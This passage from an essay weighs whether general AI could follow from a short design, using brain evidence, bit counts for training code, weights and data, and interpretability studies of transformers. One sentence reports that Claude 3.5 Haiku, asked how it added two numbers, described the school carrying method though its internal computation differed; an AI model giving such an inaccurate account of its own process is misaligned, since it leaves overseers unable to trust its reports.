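Some children who lose language areas in the left half of the brain around birth still learn to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. But those areas also help with language in healthy people. More often, a stroke around birth leaves lifelong disabilities, even though the brain should be most adaptable at that age. This is hard to explain if the surviving cortex can do any job. It is easier to reconcile with a single learning method, because a large stroke also destroys long-range connections, and cortex can't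 learn from signals that never reach it.

The evidence from blind people is disputed too. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* cites blind people who navigate by echoes and process the clicks largely in "re-purposed" visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that such effects occur mostly in higher visual areas, some of which may also respond to touch or sound in sighted people. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind readers' errors in braille. Makin and Krakauer find this suspicious because the pulses did more harm there than over the area for touch, even though braille readers still depend on touch. The pulses may have disrupted language processing, or their effects may have spread to other areas.

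Some visual signals reach the auditory cortex even in normal ferrets, and *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* investigates where they come from. The rewiring may therefore have strengthened visual input that was already there. Sharma and colleagues found no visual response in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their imaging method could easily have missed a few scattered neurons.

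Much of this criticism is compatible with a uniform cortex. If all areas perform the same operation, none has to change what it computes when its input changes. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret result by proposing that the auditory cortex has a general ability that doesn't depend on the type of input. They quote the original researchers, who similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas perform the same standard operations for every sense. A design could therefore use mostly the same code for early vision and early hearing. We can't tell from the ferret experiment whether the same code would also cover planning or language.

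### A general learner steered by innate circuits

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the "lifetime anchor" essay, holds a view in between. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. It starts with a learning method and a rough layout but almost no useful knowledge. The steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, has many innate circuits for things such as hunger, pain, fear and social feelings. It sends the learning system signals about what is good, bad or worth attention.

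The two systems can produce abilities that look like innate modules. For example, a crude circuit in the brainstem could make a baby look towards anything resembling a face. The baby would then see many faces, and its cortex would become good at recognising them. The genome would need to specify only the crude detector, which is much simpler than the finished skill. Innate steering could also explain the human universals that Nielsen lists and the inherited digging habits of deer mice.

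Siletti and colleagues' atlas fits this view fairly well, because it shows great diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which are evolutionarily old. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore be outside the part that does most of the learning. But cell diversity is only indirect evidence about how long a design is, and the cortex also has many cell types.

An AI would need a version of the learning system but could do without most of the steering system. Evolutionary psychologists' standard examples of innate programs include foraging, mate choice, sleep management, heart rate regulation and watching for predators, none of which an AI needs. The steering system's replacement could be short, such as a reward for accurate predictions and completed tasks. Some innate steering probably helps learning, for instance by making children curious and interested in speech, but developers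 can achieve part of this by choosing the training data. They would need more of the steering system to give an AI human-like social feelings, which Byrnes considers important for safety. Those feelings concern the AI's motives, and it could be generally intelligent without them.

The cortex may not start with so little. Makin and Krakauer point out that the brain's map of the body is largely in place at birth, although there is little to experience in the womb. A general learner could perhaps build this map from the fetus's own movements, but genes may specify much of it directly. Even supporters of the universal learning view divide the brain into six main subsystems, including a memory system in the hippocampus and a control system in the basal ganglia. If the learning system consists of several methods, the design has to include all of them.

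### The evolutionary argument from chimpanzees

Another argument for a simple design starts from how recently humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor, which Nielsen puts at about five million years ago. Chimpanzees don't do science or hold conversations, so whatever makes humans generally intelligent presumably evolved since then. Evolution is slow, so the change must have been small.

A rough calculation supports this. At twenty years per generation, five million years is 250,000 generations. Suppose natural selection established one useful mutation per generation, which is probably generous. Specifying each mutation takes about 33 bits, enough to pick one of three billion positions in the genome and one of three replacement letters. All the mutations together would take about eight million bits, which is well below the 125 million that Nielsen allowed for the difference between the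 two brains and slightly less than the size of the program Carmack predicts.

But like Nielsen's figure, those eight million bits cover only the changes to an ape's brain, so the chimpanzee argument doesn't limit how complex that brain already was. Yudkowsky stresses how much was already there. In his account, our ancestors accumulated more and more complicated systems without general intelligence, until they had all the parts and a small last step could combine them. He therefore thinks AI researchers should study the "vast store of complexity" that separates a human from an amoeba.

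That step may have been mostly an increase in size. A human brain is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. If neurons come from dividing cells, fewer than two extra rounds of division would triple their number, and a genome could specify that in very few bits. The rewiring experiments suggest how an animal might use the extra tissue. According to Georgia State University, existing inputs competed for the new cortex as primate brains grew, which provided more circuits for processing. If general intelligence came from more of the same cortex, apes already had most of the learning method and lacked only the extra tissue.

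Size can't be the whole explanation, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. But nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, so the number of neurons in the cortex may matter more than weight. Humans have far more cortical neurons than elephants or chimpanzees.

Culture accounts for much of the visible difference between humans and chimpanzees. Farming, writing and science all appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years, with little genetic change, and no individual could have invented them all. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were much better at social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone else. So humans may have become generally intelligent largely by learning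 from each other. Because the children were so young, though, the test doesn't rule out differences in reasoning that appear later.

Exposure to human culture is not enough either. Chimpanzees raised almost like children learned some signs or symbols, but none learned to read books or do algebra. Humans and chimpanzees must differ innately in what they can learn. The difference could be small, such as a stronger drive to imitate, a longer childhood or some special machinery for language, and a larger brain would help with all of these.

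These explanations would make the last step, from ape-level to human-level intelligence, easy for an AI developer. Making the system larger takes more hardware but almost no extra code, and accumulated culture is available as text and video. The developer would still have to write a program that learns as well as an ape does. The chimpanzee argument sets no limit on how long that program must be, because humans and chimpanzees inherited that part of the design from the same ancestors.

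## Short code, large weights: what today's AI systems show

People can only estimate the length of the brain's starting program, because nobody wrote it. Developers wrote the starting programs of today's language models and have published some of them. These programs are very short, while a large trained model takes up trillions of bits. Whether such a model counts as a compact design depends on where those bits come from and what they do.

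### The training program

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published this whole procedure in 200 lines of Python, without any machine-learning libraries. In *microgpt*, he describes everything the file leaves out as "just efficiency".

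The program learns from a list of 32,000 first names and starts with 4,192 random weights. At each step it takes one name, predicts every letter from the letters before it, and measures the error. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After 1,000 steps the error has fallen to about 2.4 from 3.3, the result of random guessing among 27 symbols. The program can then make up names such as "kamon" and "karai".

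Karpathy's source file has 175 non-blank lines and fewer than 10,000 characters, so it takes up less than 80,000 bits even before compression. The program that John Carmack predicts for AGI is more than a hundred times as long.

Making up names is far from intelligence, but much larger models use nearly the same design with more layers, weights and text. In 2023 Karpathy released nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models with about 600 lines of code, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2023) in *nanoGPT*. Karpathy's later nanochat is a complete chat system, including a web page for talking to the model. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, says it has about 8,000 lines, or 2.6 million bits at 320 bits per line. Training for four hours on eight rented graphics processors costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation.

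The project's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* records how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a collection of tests. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours. By February 2026 nanochat needed 2.76 hours and scored slightly higher. Some of the speedup comes from faster chips, but a few thousand lines of code are enough to build what was a leading model seven years earlier.

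### Weights and training text

The code, the data and the random seed together determine the weights, so the weights are not a separate ingredient, even though they are much larger than the code. In the toy program, Python stores each of the 4,192 weights in 64 bits, for a total of 268,288 bits, over three times the length of the code. The program reads only one name per step, so training uses just 1,000 of the names. None has more than 15 letters, so with an end marker for each, they contain at most 16,000 symbols, or about 76,000 bits. The program always uses the same random seed, so anyone who has the code and those names can rerun the training and get the same weights. With Python as the reference language, the weights therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 156,000 bits.

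The same limit holds for a model of any size, but a large model trains on so much text that the limit is not very informative. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte, at 8 bits each. That is about 13,000 times as much information as the functional part of the human genome holds, but only 1/450 of the wiring list of a human brain. Moonshot reported training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, the text comes to about 5 × 10^14 bits, or sixty times as much as the weights.

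Engineers often can't reproduce a training run of this size bit for bit. Thousands of chips add up numbers in an order that varies slightly, which changes the rounding, and the small differences grow. Reproducing one model exactly would require a record of all these variations. But a second run with different variations would produce a model about as capable, so the variations are no more part of the design than the random wiring of a particular brain is.

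The amount of data these systems need is a more serious reservation. A child who hears 30,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 220 million words, and Kimi K2's training text is roughly 50,000 times as long. A short program that needs this much text is a compact design only if the text is already available. A program that learned equally well from as many words as a child hears might have to be considerably longer.

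### Language models as compressors

Researchers use the connection between prediction and compression to estimate how much of the text ends up in the weights. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of $p$, a method called arithmetic coding can record that symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "AIXI". The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 45%, so the coder narrows the range to 0–0.45. The model then gives "I" a probability of 60%, and the coder narrows the range to 0.09–0.36. After all four letters, seven binary digits identify the final range. A receiver with the same model can retrace these steps to recover the word.

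A model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits. *LLMZip* (2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, to compress a megabyte of English to about 0.71 bits per character. That is less than the one bit per letter Michael Nielsen assumed.

Delétang and colleagues compared language models with ordinary compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

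| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, with the weights included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |

The small transformer learned Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the photographs. Llama 2 compressed photographs and speech better than the general-purpose compressors. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, beat even the specialised formats. It reduced photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so this is good evidence that it had learned something more general than facts about words. It had to find the patterns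 in each image or recording from at most about two kilobytes at a time.

As the last column shows, a receiver who doesn't have Llama 2's 14 gigabytes of weights would need fourteen times as much data as the original text. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count the weights as part of the compressed message. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the size of the weights becomes negligible when the same model compresses enough text. On the Wikipedia figures, Llama 2 saves about 14% of the original size compared with LZMA2, so the savings would outweigh the size of the weights after about 100 gigabytes of text.

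Another method, prequential coding, avoids sending the weights at all. Sender and receiver start with the same training script and the same untrained network. The sender uses this network to encode the first piece of text, inefficiently. Both sides then train on that piece, and the sender encodes the next piece with the slightly better network. They repeat this until the receiver has the whole text and an identical trained network. The total message is the encoded text plus the script. Ordinary compressors can't find this short description from the finished weights. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on a transformer's weights, it reduced their size by only about 8%.

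### How much training extracts

Finzi and colleagues use the same procedure to estimate how much structure a model has absorbed. Early in training, each piece of text costs more bits than it would with the finished model. They add up the excess:

$$\text{bits absorbed} \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

Here $Z_i$ is a piece of the training text, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the finished model. On a graph of the prediction error during training, the total is the area between the curve and its final level. Random text gives a total near zero because the error never falls. Very simple text also gives a small total because the error falls quickly and then levels off.

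For large models, the error follows a regular curve as the amount of text grows. Finzi and colleagues derive that on $D$ tokens the total is about

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ and $D_0$ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. DeepMind's 2022 constants for the Chinchilla models are $\beta = 0.28$ and $D_0^{\beta} = 410.7$. For 15.5 trillion tokens, they give about 7 × 10^11 bits after conversion from natural logarithms. Epoch AI re-estimated the constants from the same experiments in 2024, and its values give about 4 × 10^11. Both figures could be too high, since Finzi and colleagues report that a stricter method usually gives results several times smaller. They also apply constants from one family of models to a very different one, so only the order of magnitude means much.

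Direct tests of memory give a higher limit. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained transformers on random data, which has no patterns, so a model can improve only by memorising. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. The number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight from 96 experiments in which small transformers had to memorise random labels.

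| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Code of microgpt | under 80,000 |
| Code of nanochat | 2.6 million |
| Structure that a model absorbs from 15.5 trillion tokens (estimate) | 4–7 × 10^11 |
| Most that a trillion weights could memorise, at 2–3.6 bits each | 2–3.6 × 10^12 |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits each | 8 × 10^12 |
| The training text at 0.71 bits per character | 4.4 × 10^13 |
| The training text, uncompressed | 5 × 10^14 |

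On these estimates, the model absorbs only one or two per cent of the information in its text. The rest consists of details it can't predict, such as which of several suitable words a writer chose. The model still absorbs roughly a thousand times as much information as the functional genome contains.

Much of what the weights store is probably encyclopaedic knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. A person can be generally intelligent while knowing only a tiny fraction of those facts, so we can't infer from the size of the weights how much of the learned content general intelligence requires.

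### What the count leaves out

The most obvious omission is the software these programs need to run. Karpathy's 200 lines need a Python interpreter, but an interpreter or compiler counts as part of the reference computer. nanochat also needs PyTorch, a machine-learning library with well over a million lines. PyTorch isn't essential to the method, though. In 2024 Karpathy published llm.c, whose simplest version trains GPT-2 in about a thousand lines of plain C.

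Making a training program efficient takes a lot of code. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Llama 3 70B takes 10^25 operations. At ten million of these operations a second, an optimistic rate for a plain Python program, the training would take 32 billion years. To finish in a few months, a program has to split the work among thousands of chips, keep them all busy and recover when some of them fail. This takes much more code than the learning method itself. The shortest program that can train a large language model in that time is therefore probably tens of thousands of lines or longer. Nearly all the additional code, however, would be equally useful for other large computations, such as weather forecasting.

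Developers also choose the data. Finzi and colleagues say that developers design the mixture through a lot of trial and error, guided by loose ideas such as "diversity". These choices can matter a great deal. In one experiment by Finzi and colleagues, some models trained on records of chess games that gave the moves before the board position, and others on records that gave the position first. After further training, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first models were much better at judging which side was ahead. The choice of order takes one bit to record. Recording the proportions for a mixture of 1,000 sources takes about 10,000 bits, at ten bits each.

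Developers select individual pages by writing rules or training a small model to recognise good ones, so the description only has to include the rules or the examples that the small model learned from. This avoids listing a decision for every page, which would take up to 4.7 billion bits for a filter that keeps one in ten of ten billion pages. Part of the recipe can also be automated. Yiding Jiang and colleagues developed a method that keeps shifting the mixture towards sources on which the model is improving fastest. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, it beat sampling uniformly from the whole collection.

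Human feedback adds little information. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine possible answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so one ranking contains at most 18.5 bits, and all the rankings together contain at most about 610,000 bits. Turing's limit on what a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments applies here. OpenAI also used about 13,000 prompts with model answers. At 2,000 characters per answer and one bit per character, these answers would add 26 million bits. Companies now collect much more feedback, but even a hundred million yes-or-no judgements would contain at most a sixth as much information as the functional genome.

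If today's AI systems contain a hidden kludge, it is most likely in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The checking rule can be very simple. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that rewarding a model for correct final answers and a required format raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. But for skills such as managing a spreadsheet or repairing a large program, people have to build a simulated workplace and a test of success. Suppose a company had 100,000 such tasks, each with 500 lines of handwritten code. At 320 bits per line, the code would total 16 billion bits, nearly 27 times as much information as the functional genome.

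Outsiders can't check how much handwritten material the leading companies use, since they publish little about it. The amount wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because pupils with a general ability to learn also work through long exercise books. The kludge view predicts that each new skill will need its own set of training tasks. A company could test this by leaving out a whole family of tasks, such as everything to do with spreadsheets, and measuring how much training on the rest improves the model's work on spreadsheets. A large improvement would mean that the tasks mostly teach skills that carry over to other work. If there were hardly any improvement, developers would be adding abilities one by one, through the training data instead of the code.

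### Nielsen's thousand lines

In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or "a really easily-described neural network", that implements artificial intelligence. By intelligence he meant abilities that match or exceed human thinking, and people still dispute whether the best language models meet that standard. If they do, or if a larger model of the same kind will, then whether Nielsen was right depends on what counts as the program.

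If only the learning method counts, and running time doesn't, the forecast about code comes close to failing, since a thousand lines are enough for the basic method and a simple form of reinforcement learning. The forecast about networks does worse, because Karpathy defines his network in about forty lines and sets its size with a few numbers. Modern models add refinements, such as a better way of marking each token's position, but a short description still covers them.

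The forecast about code holds if the program has to finish training within a human lifetime on real computers. Nanochat has eight times as much code as Nielsen's limit allows, yet for $100 it produces a model only about as good as GPT-2, and it relies on a large library to do so.

The forecast also holds, by an enormous margin, if the finished weights count. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take as much space as 25 billion lines of code. Nielsen probably didn't intend to count weights, because his estimate for the brain uses the genome and leaves out everything a person learns. But counting only the code that runs a finished model would be too lenient, because a single line that downloads a finished AGI would then qualify as a short program for AGI. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) describes a program of about 24,000 bits that holds a conversation, but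 it loads GPT-2's weights from a separate file.

The first count, with a time limit added, matches the question about a compact design. By that count, Nielsen's thousand lines were too few. Carmack's tens of thousands look about right for the code, as long as we exclude general-purpose libraries and the training tasks turn out to be a way of teaching the system rather than part of its design.

### One clean algorithm

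A short training program could still produce a kludge, a network made up of millions of unrelated rules that each work for a narrow range of inputs. Researchers have looked inside trained networks and found both clean algorithms and collections of narrow rules.

The clearest example of a clean algorithm comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 of these sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised those but failed on the others. After thousands more passes through the same sums, it got nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

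Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face with 113 positions, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ with

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. On a single circle with $k=1$, the neighbouring answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the maximum of 1. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores the maximum on all of them. Removing every other frequency from the network's output did no harm, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found the actual method. More than 200,000 weights had come to implement a rule that fits on a few lines.

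Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the network or its training could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task, and that some networks ran several algorithms side by side. Addition on a circle is also an unusually tidy problem, and the network had nothing else to learn.

Limited capacity may be one reason networks learn general rules. Morris and colleagues observed that language models memorise their training data until their capacity is full, then begin to generalise. A rule takes less space than the examples it covers, so a network that has run out of room does better by learning one.

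### Many overlapping rules

Large language models seem to do arithmetic in a much messier way. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models with billions of weights, including Llama 3 8B. They copied a model's internal activity on one arithmetic problem into its run on another to see which parts of the network changed the answer. Fewer than 2% of the neurons in each relevant layer accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance.

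Each of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb: one might respond when the result falls in a certain range, and another when a number ends in a particular digit. For 47 + 36, some neurons could favour every answer between 80 and 90, while others favoured every answer that ends in 3. Only 83 gets support from both groups. Nikankin and colleagues found no single procedure like the one children learn at school, and called the method a "bag of heuristics". This fits François Chollet's claim that language models mostly retrieve small stored programs. If there were 3,000 such rules at 100 bits each, they would take 300,000 bits, while ten lines of code for the school method take about 3,200.

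In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5. The two combine to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one.

The rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found may be more orderly than they look. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three language models of similar size, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add them by rotation. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10 will respond to every number that ends in, say, 3. On its own, that neuron looks like a separate rule of thumb, even though it is part of a regular system. Counting neurons is therefore a poor way to estimate how many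 independent rules a network has learned.

Arithmetic is also an odd skill to judge a language model by. A model that answers immediately has to produce the answer in one pass through its layers, like a person blurting out a sum. If it writes out the steps, it can follow the method taught in school and use the text as scratch paper.

Other work on the same model found parts with a wide range of uses. *J-Space* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's study also traced multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and circuits that serve several languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. A collection of unrelated rules would share less as the network grew, because a larger network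 has more room to keep the languages separate.

### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many parts of a model seem to use a common format. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and people become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The researchers looked for something with the same function as this workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on two related models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

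At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to this list affect what the model is disposed to say, now or later. For layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 pieces of text, so that the result reflects a general readiness to say a word and not its role in one sentence. This gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the list. At most about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

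The researchers could read the model's intermediate steps this way. They told it to calculate 3² − 2 silently while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither word.

They also changed the contents of the workspace. When they asked the model to think of a sport, it settled on soccer. They then swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and it answered "rugby". To check whether other activity could have the same effect, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the workspace, which held 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it, which held the rest. Swapping the part inside the workspace moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. The 5% fell to zero when they prevented the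 concept from re-entering the workspace.

When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model had trouble with more complex reasoning but could still write fluently. Much of what it does therefore happens outside the workspace. For example, it chose an adjective where the grammar required one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the workspace only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next.

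Gurnee and colleagues' account combines elements of both positions. Most of the processing could be as varied as Minsky's society of agents, but the parts don't need a separate connection for every pair. If 1,000 specialised processes each had to translate their results for every other process, the system would need 999,000 translations. With a common format, each process needs only one way to write and one way to read, or 2,000 in total. A format that many parts share is therefore evidence that the system isn't a kludge.

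The evidence has limits. Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, so it is not very surprising that the directions control its answers. The results on silent reasoning are more informative. The method only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its creators describe it as approximate and incomplete. A share of variation also doesn't measure complexity, and nobody has measured how many bits it would take to describe either the workspace or the processes around it.

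The comparison with the brain is looser still, because the model has no clearly separate input processors and information passes through its layers once, whereas global workspace theory relies on loops in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discussed the work with Anthropic in May and June 2026, and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Outsiders can try the method on models with public weights to see whether the workspace is peculiar to Claude.

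Karpathy's short file contains the shared list that every layer reads and adds to, but no instruction to reserve a small part of it as a workspace for thoughts the model can report. If the finding holds up, training on text was enough to produce a general way of joining specialised parts, so the starting program didn't have to include one.

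## Proposals for a compact reasoning program with separate knowledge

A trained language model stores facts and ways of reasoning together in the same weights. Some researchers think a better design would separate them, and that the reasoning part would be small. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC puzzle tests, made a claim of this kind in March 2026 in a podcast interview, Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. One segment is titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to an automated summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he said that AGI could be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base, and that it could arrive as early as 2030.

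At 320 bits per line, 10,000 lines come to 3.2 million bits, which is about a third of the length John Carmack predicts and slightly more than the length of Karpathy's nanochat. A program of that length can already train a language model. Chollet's proposal is surprising because he wants the program to learn from far less data than a language model does and to generalise better.

He likens this program to the scientific method, which fits on a page: propose a hypothesis, test it, and revise it if it fails. But that page leaves out how to think of a hypothesis worth testing, and the 10,000 lines would have to include a good way to do this.

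Karpathy has a related idea, the "cognitive core", which he described in 2025 as a model with a few billion weights that lacks most encyclopaedic knowledge but can still think, use tools and look things up. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he suggested that a billion weights might eventually be enough. At 8 bits each, they would take up 8 billion bits, or 2,500 times as much as Chollet's code. But the two figures measure different things, because Karpathy's core is learned in training, while Chollet and Carmack are talking about code that people write.

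### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program may beat everyone at chess and be unable to learn anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

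$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

and the system's intelligence is a weighted average over many tasks.

All the terms except skill are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. The priors are the fraction that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, divided by the same total. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

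Suppose the shortest adequate program takes 1,000 bits, and two systems both start with 100 of them. One reaches the required skill after receiving 300 relevant bits and the other after 900. Their denominators are 0.4 and 1.0, so if generalisation difficulty is the same, the first system scores 2.5 times as high on this task.

This definition doesn't favour short designs. The priors include only information relevant to the task, so even enormous size barely lowers a system's score. Chollet also says that innate learning strategies shouldn't count against a system, because they are the intelligence he wants to measure. A kludge of ten thousand learning tricks could therefore get an excellent score. His claim about 10,000 lines is separate and needs its own evidence.

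*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. This matters in practice for AGI because a system that learns slowly could still learn to do everything a person can, if its owners can afford the training.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. He created ARC (later renamed ARC-AGI-1) as a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by shifting every object one cell to the right. The solver is then given a new first grid and must produce the second with every cell correct, usually within two attempts.

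The puzzles assume only the knowledge Chollet considers innate in humans, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. He rejects both the view that the mind starts as a blank slate and the view that it is a collection of special-purpose programs, and he recommends building these four kinds of knowledge into AI systems. He expects them to take up little room, because evolution adds information to genes very slowly and people share most of this knowledge with other primates.

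### Searching for the shortest model

In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop started a laboratory called Ndea to build such a system. Ndea's stated first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves a given problem. Its models would be symbolic, made of explicit rules instead of millions of adjustable numbers. Chollet wants the shortest such model that explains the data, because he expects it to generalise best.

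This is the minimum description length principle, a practical relative of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) states it as

$$L(M,D)=L(M)+L(D\mid M).$$

$L(M)$ is the length of the model, and $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of the data when described using the model. A model that is too simple leaves a lot of data to write out, and one that is too complex adds more length than it saves.

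*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) works through one puzzle. The initial model, which says almost nothing about the grids, has a length of 18 and leaves 12,359 units of data to describe. The model that solves the puzzle is seven times as long, at 127, but cuts the rest to 1,711. The total falls from 12,377 to 1,839. The second grid of each pair then costs nothing, because the model can work it out from the first. (Each example counts ten times in these figures.)

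In 2019, however, Chollet argued that the shortest program for past data often generalises badly. Suppose the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. Chollet wrote that a program needs extra space to be prepared for surprises, and that the shortest program leaves out whatever it doesn't need for past data.

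The two positions are compatible if the system keeps its old data. The shortest model can then be provisional, and the system can look for a new one when something unexpected happens. This might be a good reason to give a small program a large knowledge base. It also means a compact reasoner can't discard its original data after compressing it.

The bigger difficulty is finding the short model. Gradient descent improves a neural network through many slight changes to its weights, but a symbolic program has no equally slight changes, because altering one instruction can break the whole program. Ndea's answer is a method that Chollet calls "symbolic descent". It would be the counterpart of gradient descent for rules, and it would have to provide a short way of learning from programs that almost work, which AIXI lacks.

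Deep learning is supposed to help with the search. The Decoder describes a design in which a neural network suggests promising functions from a library, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. With a library of 1,000 functions, there are 10^15 ways to choose five in a row. If the network narrows each choice to ten, only 100,000 are left. The system then adds useful new functions to the library, so a later program can do in one step what used to take twenty.

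Chollet put the chance of success at around 10–15% in the Y Combinator interview, according to Summify, and called it "a small but real chance" when he announced the laboratory (The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*). Those odds are for one laboratory's approach, which could fail to find the 10,000 lines even if he is right about them.

### Whether reasoning and knowledge come apart

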